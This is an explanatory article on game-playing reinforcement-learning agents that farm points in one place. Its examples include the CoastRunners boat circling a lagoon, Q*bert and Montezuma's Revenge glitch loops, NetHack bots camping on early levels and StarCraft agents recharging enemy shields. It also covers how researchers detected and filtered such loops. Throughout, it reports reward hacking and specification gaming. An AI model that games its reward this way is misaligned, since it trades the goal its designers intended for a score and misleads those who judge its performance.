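# Game-playing agents that stay in one place to collect points without end

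## What does it mean for an agent to farm points in one place?

Researchers often use video games to train and test programs that learn by trial and error. Such a program, called an agent, plays a game many times and adjusts its play to raise its score. A higher score usually means better play, but sometimes the agent finds a spot where points keep arriving, stays there, and ignores the rest of the game. Gamers call this farming when people do it. Some farming spots come from a bug, some from ordinary features such as items that reappear after a while, and some from a flaw in a reward the researchers designed. Few of these agents stay completely still, and most repeat a short circuit.

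The standard example comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post about an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for getting round the course, though most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI had assumed that the score would still reflect the race, so it had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

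In a boat race, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to return just as they reappeared. It did not finish the race, and it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track, but it still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

OpenAI also claims that circling the lagoon earned more points than anyone could earn by completing the course normally. This is a stronger claim than the comparison with human players, who might simply have played poorly. If it is true, circling was the better way to play, judged by points alone. OpenAI gave no raw scores in the post, so it is hard to tell how much better circling was.

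### How a score turns into a reward

The boat was trained with reinforcement learning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about machine learning that surprised the people doing it, describes this method as learning to maximise a numerical reward through trial and error. Its example is a cleaning robot that receives positive rewards for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative rewards for breaking it.

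In the boat race, a state is the situation at one moment, including where the boat is, which way it points, and which targets are standing. An action is what the agent does next, such as steering left. The game then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions from what it observes, and these days it is usually a neural network. Training typically starts with a policy that acts more or less at random, and an algorithm adjusts it so that actions that led to a lot of reward become more frequent.

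Only the reward could represent the race in the training procedure. If the reward comes from targets, then the adjustments depend on targets, and getting nearer to the finish line matters only where targets happen to lie in that direction.

Much of the evidence on farming comes from old Atari games, where the standard source of reward is the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). This software runs Atari 2600 games in an emulator, a program that imitates the original console. At each step, it gives the agent the screen and a reward equal to the change in score. If the score goes from 200 to 250, the reward is 50, and if the score doesn't change, the reward is 0, even if the agent made a good move.

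This bookkeeping can go wrong in ways unrelated to how well the agent plays. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, describe a case in the game Asterix, where the score counter rolls over to zero at one million and the emulator then gives a reward of minus one million. Their agent was playing almost perfectly, but its reported scores climbed to a million and then fell to seemingly random values below it. Many Atari researchers also trim the reward before the agent receives it, so that anything above 1 counts as 1 and anything below −1 counts as −1. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that an agent trained this way does better from many small gains than from one large one.

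An episode is one run of the game, from the start until game over or a time limit. Toromanoff and colleagues note that some researchers stop Atari episodes after 5 minutes and others after 30. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a trained agent never dies and its score grows more or less in proportion to the time allowed, so the same agent scores about six times as much under the longer limit. The score of any agent that has found a steady source of points likewise depends mostly on how long the researchers let it run.

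One more quantity is needed, the discount factor, which researchers write γ (gamma). It is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by it. What the agent tries to make large is then the discounted sum

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and so on. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward that comes 100 steps later counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰ of its face value, or about 0.37. Atari agents often choose a new action only every fourth frame, and the games run at 60 frames a second, so those 100 steps take less than seven seconds. A reward a full minute away (900 steps) keeps roughly one ten-thousandth of its value. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. A place that pays 1 at every step for ever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100.

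### What counts as a reward loop

A reward loop here means a state or short circuit of states that gives the agent reward each time it goes through. The agent must be able to repeat the loop, the loop must stay within a small part of the game, and repeating it must bring the agent no closer to the goal the designers had in mind.

The lagoon meets all of these conditions. The targets come back, so the boat can hit them again. The boat circles in one corner of the course, and its laps there never move it further along the race.

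The repetition condition excludes a boat that makes a detour for a one-off bonus, which is greedy play rather than farming. The small-area condition excludes a player who travels the entire map collecting whatever has grown back, although some areas will be borderline.

The condition about the goal matters most, as Atlantis shows. The player defends a city by firing at attackers from fixed gun posts, so a good agent never leaves its place, never dies, and collects points for as long as the episode lasts. This resembles farming in every other respect, but shooting down attackers is the goal of Atlantis, so the agent is simply good at an easy game. Endless play is therefore not enough to show that an agent is farming. Toromanoff and colleagues report that Rainbow-IQN, the agent they propose, reached "infinite game time" in Asteroids in all five of its training runs, but one would have to watch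 it play to know whether it was clearing rocks as the designers intended or had found a safe corner.

The goal is the only item on the list that nobody can read off from the game's code. OpenAI describes the goal of CoastRunners "as understood by most humans". That seems good enough for a race, since hardly anyone would dispute that the goal of a race is to finish. The goal is harder to establish for an arcade game that has no ending and shows only a high score. Someone could fairly say that points are the goal there, and that an agent which collects them by any route is playing as it should. Calling this farming requires other evidence of what the designers wanted, for example that they changed the game once they saw people doing it.

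The conditions do not require a glitch or a motionless agent, because CoastRunners involves neither. A glitch is behaviour of the game or emulator that its makers did not intend. OpenAI describes no malfunction in the boat race. The targets reappear by design, and the agent returns in time to hit them again. Researchers class the result as reward hacking or specification gaming, and neither term requires a bug. The boat also moves constantly. "In one place" means that the agent spends its time in one part of the game, whether or not it stops moving.

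### Agents that do nothing at all

Some agents stop playing for an entirely different reason. They have found a way not to lose.

The best-known case is playfun, a program that plays Nintendo Entertainment System games. A companion program first examines a short recording of a person playing and looks for locations in the console's memory whose values tend to go up, on the theory that winning usually raises some of them. Playfun then searches for sequences of button presses that raise those values, rather than using reinforcement learning. This worked surprisingly well in Super Mario Bros. but terribly in Tetris, where the program stacked pieces worse than chance and never completed a line. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and left the game paused indefinitely.

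Playfun paused Tetris when the alternative was losing, and avoiding the loss explains the pause better than collecting points does. The pause may also have counted as progress, because some of the rising numbers that the program had picked out in Tetris appear to have been frame counters, which go up with time. In Bubble Bobble, where playfun also paused when it was in trouble, a memory location that tracked the background music probably kept advancing during the pause and looked like modest progress. But the counters in Tetris went up during ordinary play too, so they don't explain why the program paused instead of playing on.

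Atari agents do much the same in Tennis, without using a pause button. Toromanoff and colleagues remark that random play there produces far more negative reward than positive, and that agents respond by learning to do nothing, for instance by not serving. They mention this only in passing and give no figures, but a hypothetical example shows how it can happen. Suppose winning a point is worth 1, losing one is worth −1, and a beginner wins one point in twenty. Each point it plays then lowers its score by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 on average, while not serving leaves the score unchanged. Refusing to serve is the better policy until the agent can win about half the points, and it can only get that good by playing.

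An agent that farms points keeps raising its total, as the boat does with every lap of the lagoon. The tennis player is not farming, because its total stays at zero, and it settles for that only because the alternatives are negative. The two failures therefore call for different remedies. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend stopping an episode once the agent has gone five minutes without any reward, mainly because an emulator bug can freeze the game BattleZone so that more than 20 hours of random button presses produce neither a point nor a game over. The rule would also cut short a tennis match in which nobody serves, but it would never stop the boat, which hits its next target long before five minutes are up.

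### What arcade players did first

People were farming points decades before any learning agent did. In at least two well-known arcade games, players lingered to farm points from an enemy that the designers had added to punish lingering.

In Asteroids (Atari, 1979), the player flies a small spaceship among drifting rocks. Ed Logg, who programmed it, told Craddock in *GameDev Stories 3* that he believed he had suggested adding a flying saucer to shoot players who took too long to shoot the rocks. The finished game has a large saucer that fires at random and a small one that aims. According to a recollection quoted in Arcade Blogger's *Atari Asteroids* (2018), the small one "was about making you move".

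In Asteroids, objects that leave one side of the screen come back on the opposite side, and so do the player's shots, but the saucers could not aim across the edge. A player could therefore leave one or two rocks on the screen so that the level did not end, wait near the edge opposite the saucer, and shoot it across the boundary from a position where it could hardly shoot back. Another saucer would then appear, and the player could do the same again. Players called this lurking. The game awarded an extra life for every 10,000 points, so lurking also earned the player spare lives. The machine slowed down as it drew more of these lives on the screen, and it rebooted somewhere past 250 of them.

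Lurking relied on the saucer's poor aim, not on a malfunction. Arcade operators complained because a player who couldn't die didn't put in more coins. Atari sent out a revised program chip, and the sequel, Asteroids Deluxe (1981), had saucers that could shoot across the edge of the screen.

Joust (Williams Electronics, 1982) is closer to a true bug. The player rides a flying ostrich and fights waves of enemy riders by colliding with them from above. If a wave drags on, a pterodactyl arrives to hunt the player. Williams meant it to be very hard to kill, and it was worth bonus points. But the company altered the pterodactyl's picture the day before it finished the game, and the altered creature turned out to be easy to kill. According to MobyGames, a database of video games, the player only had to perch on a particular ledge and face the pterodactyl as it entered the screen.

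To keep collecting points this way, the player also had to keep the wave from ending. According to Museum of the Game, an online reference on arcade machines, the player lets the hands that reach out of the lava catch one of the red riders, then takes up position and kills the pterodactyls as they come in from either side. The trapped rider is still in play, so the wave continues and the pterodactyls keep coming. This player stays in one place more literally than the boat in CoastRunners does.

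Williams responded with a new ROM, the chip that holds the game's program. Collectors call the repaired version green and the earlier one yellow. A later home compilation, *Williams Arcade Classics*, shipped with the green version, and its MobyGames entry directs readers to a small program that undoes the repair and brings back the endless pterodactyls.

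## Which agents found a glitch that keeps paying?

In some Atari games, including Q*bert and Montezuma's Revenge, agents have found bugs that let them keep scoring, much as arcade players did with the pterodactyl in Joust. The lagoon in CoastRunners, by contrast, worked as designed.

### Q*bert and the level that would not end

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, changing the colour of each one by landing on it, while enemies chase the player. Once every platform has the right colour, the next level begins.

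Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on this game and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy, a method that dates from the 1970s. It starts with a neural network with 1.7 million random parameters. In each round it makes 798 copies of the network, adds different random noise to each, and has each copy play one episode. It then averages the 50 highest-scoring copies, giving the top scorer the most weight, to get the network for the next round.

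This method uses only an episode's total score, with no discount factor, so a point at the end of a long game counts as much as a point at the start. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also did not clip the rewards. They capped episodes at 25,000 steps, or nearly 28 minutes of play if each step is one action held for four frames.

One of their agents finished the first level of Q*bert and then kept hopping between platforms, apparently at random. The second level did not start, but the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed rapidly to almost a million before the episode ran out of time. By comparison, the best Q*bert agent they trained with a rival evolution strategy from OpenAI averaged 12,775 points.

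The agent could not trigger the glitch reliably. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the finished network in 30 episodes, and it scored low in 22 of them. Each episode began with a random number of steps, up to 30, in which the agent did nothing. The network was the same every time, so small differences at the start decided whether the glitch occurred. The agent seems to have learned a series of hops that triggers the glitch only from some starting conditions.

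The published averages don't show this unreliability. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three Q*bert agents for their main comparison, and the best averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050. Eight episodes at about 970,000 points and 22 at about 6,000 would produce almost exactly those two numbers, so this is very probably the agent that found the glitch. Its average is about twenty times the rival agent's 12,775, but if the estimate of 6,000 is roughly right, the rival did better from most starting positions. The other two agents averaged about 16,700 and 5,100, which is too low for even one of their 30 test episodes to have come near a million.

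Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that they did not know why the game failed to advance. According to Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating*, players have reproduced the glitch in tool-assisted speedruns, which are playthroughs put together with an emulator. If the player steps on certain blocks before the level changes, the ending of the level repeats indefinitely and adds to the score each time. This would explain the blinking and the missing second level, but Kotaku gives it only one sentence and doesn't identify the blocks or explain why they matter.

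It is also unclear how much the agent moves while it collects the points, though it certainly hops around beforehand. According to Kotaku, the game pauses between the two levels while the score goes up. If that is right, the agent's button presses probably have no effect by then, and it would be collecting points in one place more literally than the boat, which has to keep steering.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not report a fix for the glitch. They listed its discovery among the paper's contributions to show what evolution strategies can find, and they appear to have kept the glitch agent's scores in the results.

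### Q*bert and the enemy that follows over the edge

The same paper describes a second way of collecting points in Q*bert. The agent gathers some points at the start and then stops trying to complete the level. It waits until an enemy chasing it comes right up to it, and then jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies too. The agent loses a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra life. The agent then repeats the process.

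The agent can do this forever only if each jump earns enough points to replace the life it loses. Suppose the agent earns b points per jump and the game gives an extra life for every T points. The agent then loses one life per jump and gains b/T lives on average, so it never runs out if b is at least T. If b is only half of T, it loses a net half a life per jump on average, and four spare lives last about eight jumps. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the agent repeats the cycle "over and over again", which suggests that b is high enough, but they don't report a score or a number of cycles.

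This agent moves in a short circuit, and it probably doesn't need a glitch. Chrabaszcz and colleagues use the word "bug" only for the blinking platforms. An enemy that chases the player, points for killing it and extra lives for points all look like intended parts of the game. The designers seem to have balanced them badly, so a player can earn enough points by losing a life to gain another.

The exploit also depended on when the researchers chose to end an episode. Many Atari experiments end it when the agent first loses a life, and under that rule the first jump would have ended the episode. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let episodes continue until all lives were gone because they wanted the agent to be able to learn strategies that span several lives. Jumping off the pyramid to earn the next life is such a strategy, though they presumably didn't expect it.

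### The treasure room in Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores underground rooms with keys, locked doors and deadly obstacles. Points are rare. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning (2017)* lists what a player must do to earn the first points: climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy, climb a third ladder and take a key. This all happens in the first of 24 rooms. DQN, an early agent that combined reinforcement learning with a deep neural network, scored zero after 200 million frames.

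Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, approached the game with a search method instead of asking a network to learn it from scratch. The search keeps an archive of situations that it has already reached, along with the actions that led to each. To decide whether two situations are the same, it shrinks the screen to a tiny grey image of 11 by 8 pixels and compares the results. It then repeats three steps:

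1. Pick a situation from the archive.
2. Return to it by loading a saved state of the emulator.
3. Take up to 100 random actions from there, and store anything new.

If the search reaches a known situation with a higher score than before, the new route replaces the old one. A second phase trains a neural network on the best routes so it can play the game without saved states.

Ecoffet and colleagues ran the search 100 times, and 57 of the runs completed the first level. In 51 of those 57, the highest-scoring route used a bug known as the treasure room curse. The treasure room is the last room of a level. Gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing in it, and after a while the game is supposed to move the player to the next level. A specific sequence of actions prevents this, so the agent can stay in the room and collect gems indefinitely, presumably moving around to reach them.

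A few players already knew about the bug, and Ecoffet and colleagues refer to an online list of Atari secrets for it. The search found it through random actions, without a neural network. The replacement rule then helped to keep it. Every extra gem raises the score, so a route that stays longer in the treasure room replaces one that reached the same situation with fewer gems. When the search finds a better route to a situation, it also resets its count of how often it has picked that situation, which makes it more likely to pick it again. As the search found routes with more gems, it therefore returned to the room more often.

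To keep the bug out of the second phase, Ecoffet and colleagues discarded every route that ended on a lower level than the highest one in the archive. A player under the curse can't leave the treasure room, so a route that reached level 2 can't have triggered the bug on level 1. This test doesn't require anyone to recognise the curse. It could miss a route that got stuck in the treasure room of the highest level reached, but only one of the 100 runs completed level 2, so few routes can have got that far. Networks trained on the remaining routes averaged 43,763 points, compared with 34,900 for human experts.

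In another experiment, they gave the search some information about the game, including the number of the current level. The search then favoured situations on the highest level reached so far. It multiplied the chance of picking any other situation by

0.1^(highest level − current level)

so a treasure room one level back received a tenth of its normal weight, and one two levels back received a hundredth. These runs completed about nine levels on average, and none of their highest-scoring routes used the bug. The curse was still in the game, but the search spent less time on it.

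An agent can also score very highly in this game without the glitch, because every level after the third is nearly identical to it. With the usual time limit removed, the best agent trained on routes from this experiment completed 1,441 levels and scored just over 18 million points in 28.7 hours of game time, or about 174 points a second. An agent under the curse would have to collect a gem roughly every six seconds to match that rate.

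### A different bug on the last life

The later paper *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) reported another fault that can strand an agent in the treasure room. In the ALE version of Montezuma's Revenge, but not in the original game, a player on the last life can't advance to the next level.

The fault became a problem when the researchers changed how the search returns to earlier situations. Instead of loading saved states, the new version trained a neural network to travel back to them. The network learned to lose lives on purpose. Losing a life doesn't lower the score, and it puts the player back at the entrance of the room, which can be quicker than walking or can get the player past an obstacle. The agent therefore often reached the treasure room with no spare lives and could go no further.

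For this version only, Ecoffet and colleagues worked around the bug by ending the episode at the first death. Under this rule, the agent can't sacrifice lives and never reaches its last life. The researchers argue that this avoids the bug without making the game easier, which seems right, since the agent also loses the shortcuts. In the same paper, they patched a fault that made the score roll over at one million.

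The last-life bug can't explain the treasure room curse in the earlier experiments. Those searches ended each episode at the first death, to make it simpler to track which room the player was in, so no agent could have reached the treasure room on its last life. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the last-life bug only as an obstacle to progress. They don't report that the stranded agents went on collecting gems, though the agents may well have done so if gems keep appearing as they do under the curse.

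### The middle room and the returning key

In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) describe a bug in Montezuma's Revenge that they believe nobody had documented before. It occurs in the middle room of each level, which contains a torch and a rolling skull.

Five successive frames show the glitch. In the first, the player hangs on the rope on the right side of the room. The player then jumps to the left and, over the next three frames, gets closer to the platform where the skull rolls back and forth. In the fifth frame, the player touches the platform. If the player is carrying a key at that moment, the key disappears and the score goes up.

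The glitch can be repeated because the key in the first room comes back after a while. The player can then fetch it, return to the middle room, jump off the rope again and collect another reward. The circuit is much longer than the boat's, since it runs through more than one room and includes a wait for the key. Mhammedi and Cohan call it an infinite reward loop, but they don't say how many points each circuit earns or how many of their searches ended up in it.

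Their search method is especially vulnerable to such a loop. It runs 128 copies of the game at once, in four groups of 32. Each copy plays short bursts of mostly repeated random actions. Between bursts, the method picks a winner, the copy with the most points. It breaks ties by choosing the copy whose screen is least familiar, measured by how badly a neural network predicts a set of features of that screen. Copies that have lost a life continue from the winner's position, and occasionally all the other copies in the group do too. A group whose best score falls behind the overall leader's also moves to the leader's position.

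These rules always rank points above novelty, so a copy that earns a few points from the glitch beats one that has just discovered a new room without scoring. The other copies soon continue from the glitch, and the next lap can put one of them ahead again. The player can still leave the level, unlike under the treasure room curse, but the method keeps selecting copies that have stayed.

Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a routine that checks for the glitch whenever the score rises. It has two steps:

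1. **Is the player in the middle room?** The routine takes a patch of 20 by 20 pixels from a fixed part of the screen and compares it with stored patches of the middle room from different levels. If a and b are two such patches, the distance between them is √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)², where the sum runs over all 400 pixels. A small enough distance means that the player is in the middle room.
2. **Has the player just jumped off the rope?** The routine looks at the area around the rope in the last four frames and finds the largest change in any pixel from one frame to the next. A large enough change counts as a jump.

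If both answers are yes, the method treats the copy as dead, as if it had lost a life. The copy can't become the winner, and it soon continues from the position of a copy that has not used the glitch.

The second step is there because a player might earn points in the middle room without the glitch, perhaps by taking the torch. But the routine only detects this one glitch in this one game, and someone had to find the glitch before writing the routine. Ecoffet and colleagues' filter for the treasure room is less specific, because it checks only whether a route made progress. But they could apply it after the search had finished, since their archive also kept routes that didn't use the glitch. Mhammedi and Cohan's method moves its copies to the leader as it runs, so by the end there might have been no such routes left to select.

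### Is the returning key a bug too?

Mhammedi and Cohan say that the returning key is a feature of the game, and they credit Salimans and Chen with documenting it in 2018. Other accounts of the same behaviour describe the key's return as a flaw in the emulator that agents exploit.

The main argument that the designers intended the key to return is that some levels require the first room's key several times, so a player sometimes has to wait for it to come back. This is fairly strong evidence, because it would be odd to design levels that players can finish only because of a malfunction. The emulator explanation is also easy to test in principle, because if the key comes back on an original Atari console too, the emulator is not to blame. This would not prove that the designers intended it, since the mistake could be in the original program.

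The answer affects how to judge some of Mhammedi and Cohan's results. After the search, they trained neural networks on the routes it had found, and the best network averaged 263,111 points. Some of the highest-scoring networks learned to walk back and forth between the first room and a neighbouring room until the key reappeared, instead of fetching keys from distant rooms.

This is not farming by the definition used here, because the repetition brings the agent closer to the goal. The agent uses the keys to get through the level, sometimes faster than it could by any other route. If the key is a bug, the agent is exploiting a glitch, but it is still making progress. A short clip would look exactly like farming, because the agent repeats a small circuit and keeps picking up the same item.

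### A missing exit and a payment that continues

In the two clearest cases, the blinking pyramid and the treasure room curse, the game failed to move the player on and kept awarding points. Both conditions are needed for an agent to collect points without end. The frozen BattleZone game that Toromanoff and colleagues described also failed to move on, but it awarded no points, so no agent could gain from it. An ordinary treasure room awards many points, but only for a limited time before the next level starts.

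A working exit lets the agent leave after a short time, but when the exit fails, the agent stays for the rest of the episode. The researchers' time limit then determines its score, as in Atlantis. The Q*bert agent's total of nearly a million is therefore a poor measure of how well it plays.

The middle room fits this pattern only loosely, because the player is free to leave. The points there normally run out because a key opens a door, which then stays open. The glitch removes the key and awards points for it without opening a door. The key then returns, so the player can repeat this.

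The Q*bert agent that jumps off the pyramid also keeps collecting points without the game ending. It loses a life with each jump, but the points it gets for an enemy earn it another. The loop results from the number of points the designers chose to give for an enemy, not from a glitch.

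## Which agents farmed points where the game had no bug?

An agent can farm points in a game that has no bug if something worth points comes back after the agent has taken it. This is common in games. Enemies reappear so that the player always has something to fight, and damaged units heal. In CoastRunners, the targets came back. Dharna and colleagues point out that a designer can easily miss the problem. A designer might reward a player for collecting items along a path to get the player to follow it, but if the items respawn, the agent can stay and collect the same few again and again.

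The agent also has to stay alive while it waits. Some of the agents below survived only for a while, so their farming was more limited than in the treasure room curse.

### Elevator Action and four other Atari games

In Elevator Action, the player is a spy who has to collect secret documents from a tall building and escape. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent instead stayed on the first floor, though it may well have moved around there. It repeatedly killed an enemy and waited for another to appear, so the enemies were the renewed resource.

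Toromanoff and colleagues trained two agents, Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN, on each of 61 Atari games. Rainbow combines six improvements to DQN, the early agent that scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Rainbow-IQN is a version of Rainbow that estimates future reward more flexibly. Each agent saw 200 million frames of each game, or nearly 39 days of play at normal speed. At every step, the emulator had a one in four chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the one the agent had chosen. An agent therefore couldn't rely on memorising an exact sequence of button presses, so the loop in Elevator Action must have been fairly easy to keep up.

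The loop also took a long time to appear. After 50 million frames, Rainbow-IQN scored nothing in Elevator Action, while an agent pressing random buttons averaged 4,387 points. By 100 million frames it was scoring 7,360 in five minutes of play, and by 200 million, 12,455. Toromanoff and colleagues don't explain the early zeros.

They also tested the finished agents under several time limits, which makes it possible to estimate how fast the loop paid and how long it lasted. These are Rainbow's average scores in Elevator Action and in four other games where Toromanoff and colleagues report reward loops:

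| Game | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No limit | Human world record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator Action | 13,421 | 85,499 | 226,061 | none registered |
| Bank Heist | 1,563 | 1,563 | 1,563 | 82,058 |
| Kangaroo | 13,242 | 13,242 | 13,491 | 1,424,600 |
| Krull | 4,515 | 4,515 | 4,515 | 104,100 |
| Tutankham | 177 | 177 | 180 | 5,384 |

In Elevator Action, the agent earned about 2,850 points a minute over half an hour. At that rate, it would need roughly 80 minutes to earn 226,061 points, so it could keep the loop going for a long time but not forever.

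In the other four games, by contrast, Rainbow's scores hardly changed when it had more time, so it must have stopped scoring within about five minutes, most likely because it had lost all its lives. If it was looping in these games, it did not do so for long.

Bank Heist's own rules limit how long an agent can collect points in one place. The player drives a getaway car through a maze of streets, robs banks and blows up the police cars that come after each robbery. The car uses fuel, and the player gets more by driving to another town. An agent that stayed in one town could therefore keep robbing banks and destroying police cars only until it ran out of fuel.

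In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who climbs ladders to rescue her baby, collecting fruit and punching monkeys on the way. Toromanoff and colleagues report that the agent learned to collect easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next. They attribute this to poor exploration, meaning the agent rarely tried anything different enough to discover what lay beyond the first level. The repeatable points probably come from the monkeys, since more of them keep appearing while the player stays.

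It is less clear whether these loops were the best way to score points. Toromanoff and colleagues called such a loop "the actual optimal strategy" in the first version of their paper, but called the loops suboptimal in a later version. The later description fits at least four of the five games better. The human records in those four games are 23 to 106 times Rainbow's scores, so a player who played well and survived could score far more. Elevator Action has no registered record to compare with, and the loop might be the best way to score there.

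The scores are also from 2019, and Atari agents have improved a great deal since. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the usual human baseline in all 57 games of the standard Atari set, which includes Bank Heist, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham but not Elevator Action. Beating that baseline doesn't show that an agent has stopped looping, because the baseline is low. Rainbow had already beaten it in all four games, and its Kangaroo score was more than four times the human player's but less than 1 percent of the world record.

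### How clipping favours small rewards

The agents in this study received clipped rewards, so any gain of 1 point or more counted as exactly 1. Toromanoff and colleagues use Bowling to show how much this can change what an agent learns. A perfect game, with a strike in every frame, is worth 300 points, but their agent learned to avoid strikes and spares and to knock the pins down one by one.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the score changes after every ball and the player has up to two balls in each of ten frames. A strike knocks down all ten pins with the first ball, which ends the frame, and clipping reduces its reward to 1. Knocking down one pin with each ball earns 1 + 1 = 2 per frame. Over ten frames, a player who knocks down one pin with each ball therefore receives a total reward of 20, and a player who bowls only strikes receives 10, even though their real scores are 20 and 300.

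Rainbow averaged only 30 points, or about three pins a frame, compared with 23 for random play and 161 for the human baseline, which Toromanoff and colleagues regard as a beginner's score.

The Bowling agent is not farming, because the game ends after ten frames whatever the player does. But clipping can make farming more attractive in other games, since a loop tends to give small rewards often, while the alternative may give a large reward once. Toromanoff and colleagues suspect that this happened in Kangaroo. Reaching the next level may be worth more points than anything on the first one, but after clipping, the agent gets the same reward for both.

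Clipping isn't necessary for farming, however. The Q*bert agent that kept jumping off the pyramid received its full score, and it farmed anyway.

### NetHack bots that stayed near the entrance

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game that the player controls by typing. To win, the player has to go down through around 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface, which players call ascending. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and a player who dies has to start again in a newly generated dungeon.

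Researchers usually train NetHack agents on the game's own score, because almost no program would ever receive a reward if only winning counted. The score goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper into the dungeon. Dharna and colleagues report that in the 2021 NeurIPS NetHack Challenge, many high-scoring agents "camped" on the early levels and killed monsters there instead of going deeper.

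NetHack keeps creating new monsters as time passes, so an agent can keep earning points by killing them. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' report on the competition, doesn't give a number of points per kill or per minute, but one of the teams wrote there that fighting monsters accounts for the bulk of the score. The early levels are also safer than the deeper ones, so a weak character can survive there for longer. An agent that stays on the early levels still has to walk around to fight and find food.

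The ranking rules made camping more attractive. The organisers ranked entries by the number of games won, then by median score, then by mean score. No entry came close to winning, so the median decided the order. The median is the middle score when the games are sorted from worst to best. If five games score 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 8,000 and 20,000, the median is 3,000. Doubling the best score to 40,000 doesn't change the median, but increasing the two worst scores to 4,000 each raises it to 4,000.

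The competition also made every entry play a mix of characters, from sturdy Valkyries and Samurai to fragile Tourists and Healers. A team could therefore gain more by keeping its Tourists alive than by sending its Valkyries deeper. Hambro and colleagues saw signs that some teams did this deliberately. The entries placed first and third among those using neural networks appeared to stay on the first dungeon level, and reached other levels mainly by accident, for example by falling through a hole.

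Some entries also quit games once they had scored enough, to avoid using up the time allowed for the evaluation. The best neural entry quit 46 percent of its games. The CoastRunners boat had no reason ever to stop, but these entries did, because extra points in a game already comfortably above the median were worth almost nothing to the team.

Dharna and colleagues' statement that the agents learned to camp is only partly true. The top three entries overall were hand-written programs that used no machine learning. Even the best neural entry was a hybrid, with a neural network for fighting and hand-written rules for deciding when to fight, eat or explore. If it stayed on the first level, those rules were probably the reason. In such cases the human programmers, rather than the agents, found that camping raised the score, much as the arcade players did with the saucers in Asteroids.

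Hunger limits how long an agent can camp. Hambro and colleagues think that staying on the top levels contributed to the many deaths from starvation, because an agent that doesn't explore easily runs out of food. Starvation was among the most common causes of death for each of the top three hand-written bots and top three neural entries. The winning team, AutoAscend, gave its bot rules for avoiding starvation, though some of its characters still starved. The bot first ate fresh corpses that were safe to eat, so a monster it killed could provide both points and food. It then ate food it had found while exploring, and as a last resort it prayed when it was fainting, but never within 500 turns of its last prayer.

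The bot that won the competition had a median score of 5,300. A sample of 20,000 winning games by people averaged 6.98 million points, about 1,300 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair to the bot, because a player needs only 12,200 points to win, and some experts try to win with as few points as possible. This also shows that score is only a loose measure of progress. About one in twenty of the bot's Valkyries scored over 30,000, more than twice the minimum for a win, but the bot never came close to winning the game.

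Some of this camping may not have been farming. Killing monsters makes a NetHack character stronger, so a player who fights on the first few levels before going deeper may be preparing. By the definition used here, camping becomes farming when extra fights no longer bring the player closer to the amulet. For a Tourist that would die on the second level, extra fights might never stop helping. But Hambro and colleagues concluded that many teams had pursued score at the expense of getting further into the dungeon, and an agent whose rules keep it on the first level can't be preparing to go deeper.

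Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, later recorded the winning bot's games and trained neural networks to imitate them. Their best network, which also learned by playing, beat earlier purely neural agents by 25 percent on median score but still scored below the best hand-written bots. The same score had rewarded camping, so we can't tell from the improvement how much closer their agents came to winning.

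### StarCraft units that spared the enemy

In StarCraft II, a war game set in space, the point-collecting loop depends on keeping an enemy alive. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the game. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in AI controls the other side. The agents are supposed to win.

According to *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the default reward gives agents points for damaging enemy units, killing them and winning the battle. The points for damage are meant to help the agents learn, since an untrained team might never win a battle and would otherwise receive no useful reward.

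The trouble comes from the Protoss, one of the game's three races, whose units have shields on top of their health. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that attackers have to use up a unit's shield before they can reduce its health, and that the shield starts to recharge once the unit has been out of combat for a while. The reward counts damage to shields as well as to health, so the agents can earn reward from the same shield again after every recharge.

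Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped create the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that his agents learned to do this. When they had the chance to kill a Protoss unit, they let its shield recover, damaged it again, and repeated the cycle. The enemy's condition kept returning to an earlier state, but the agents could have been moving all over the small battlefield in the meantime.

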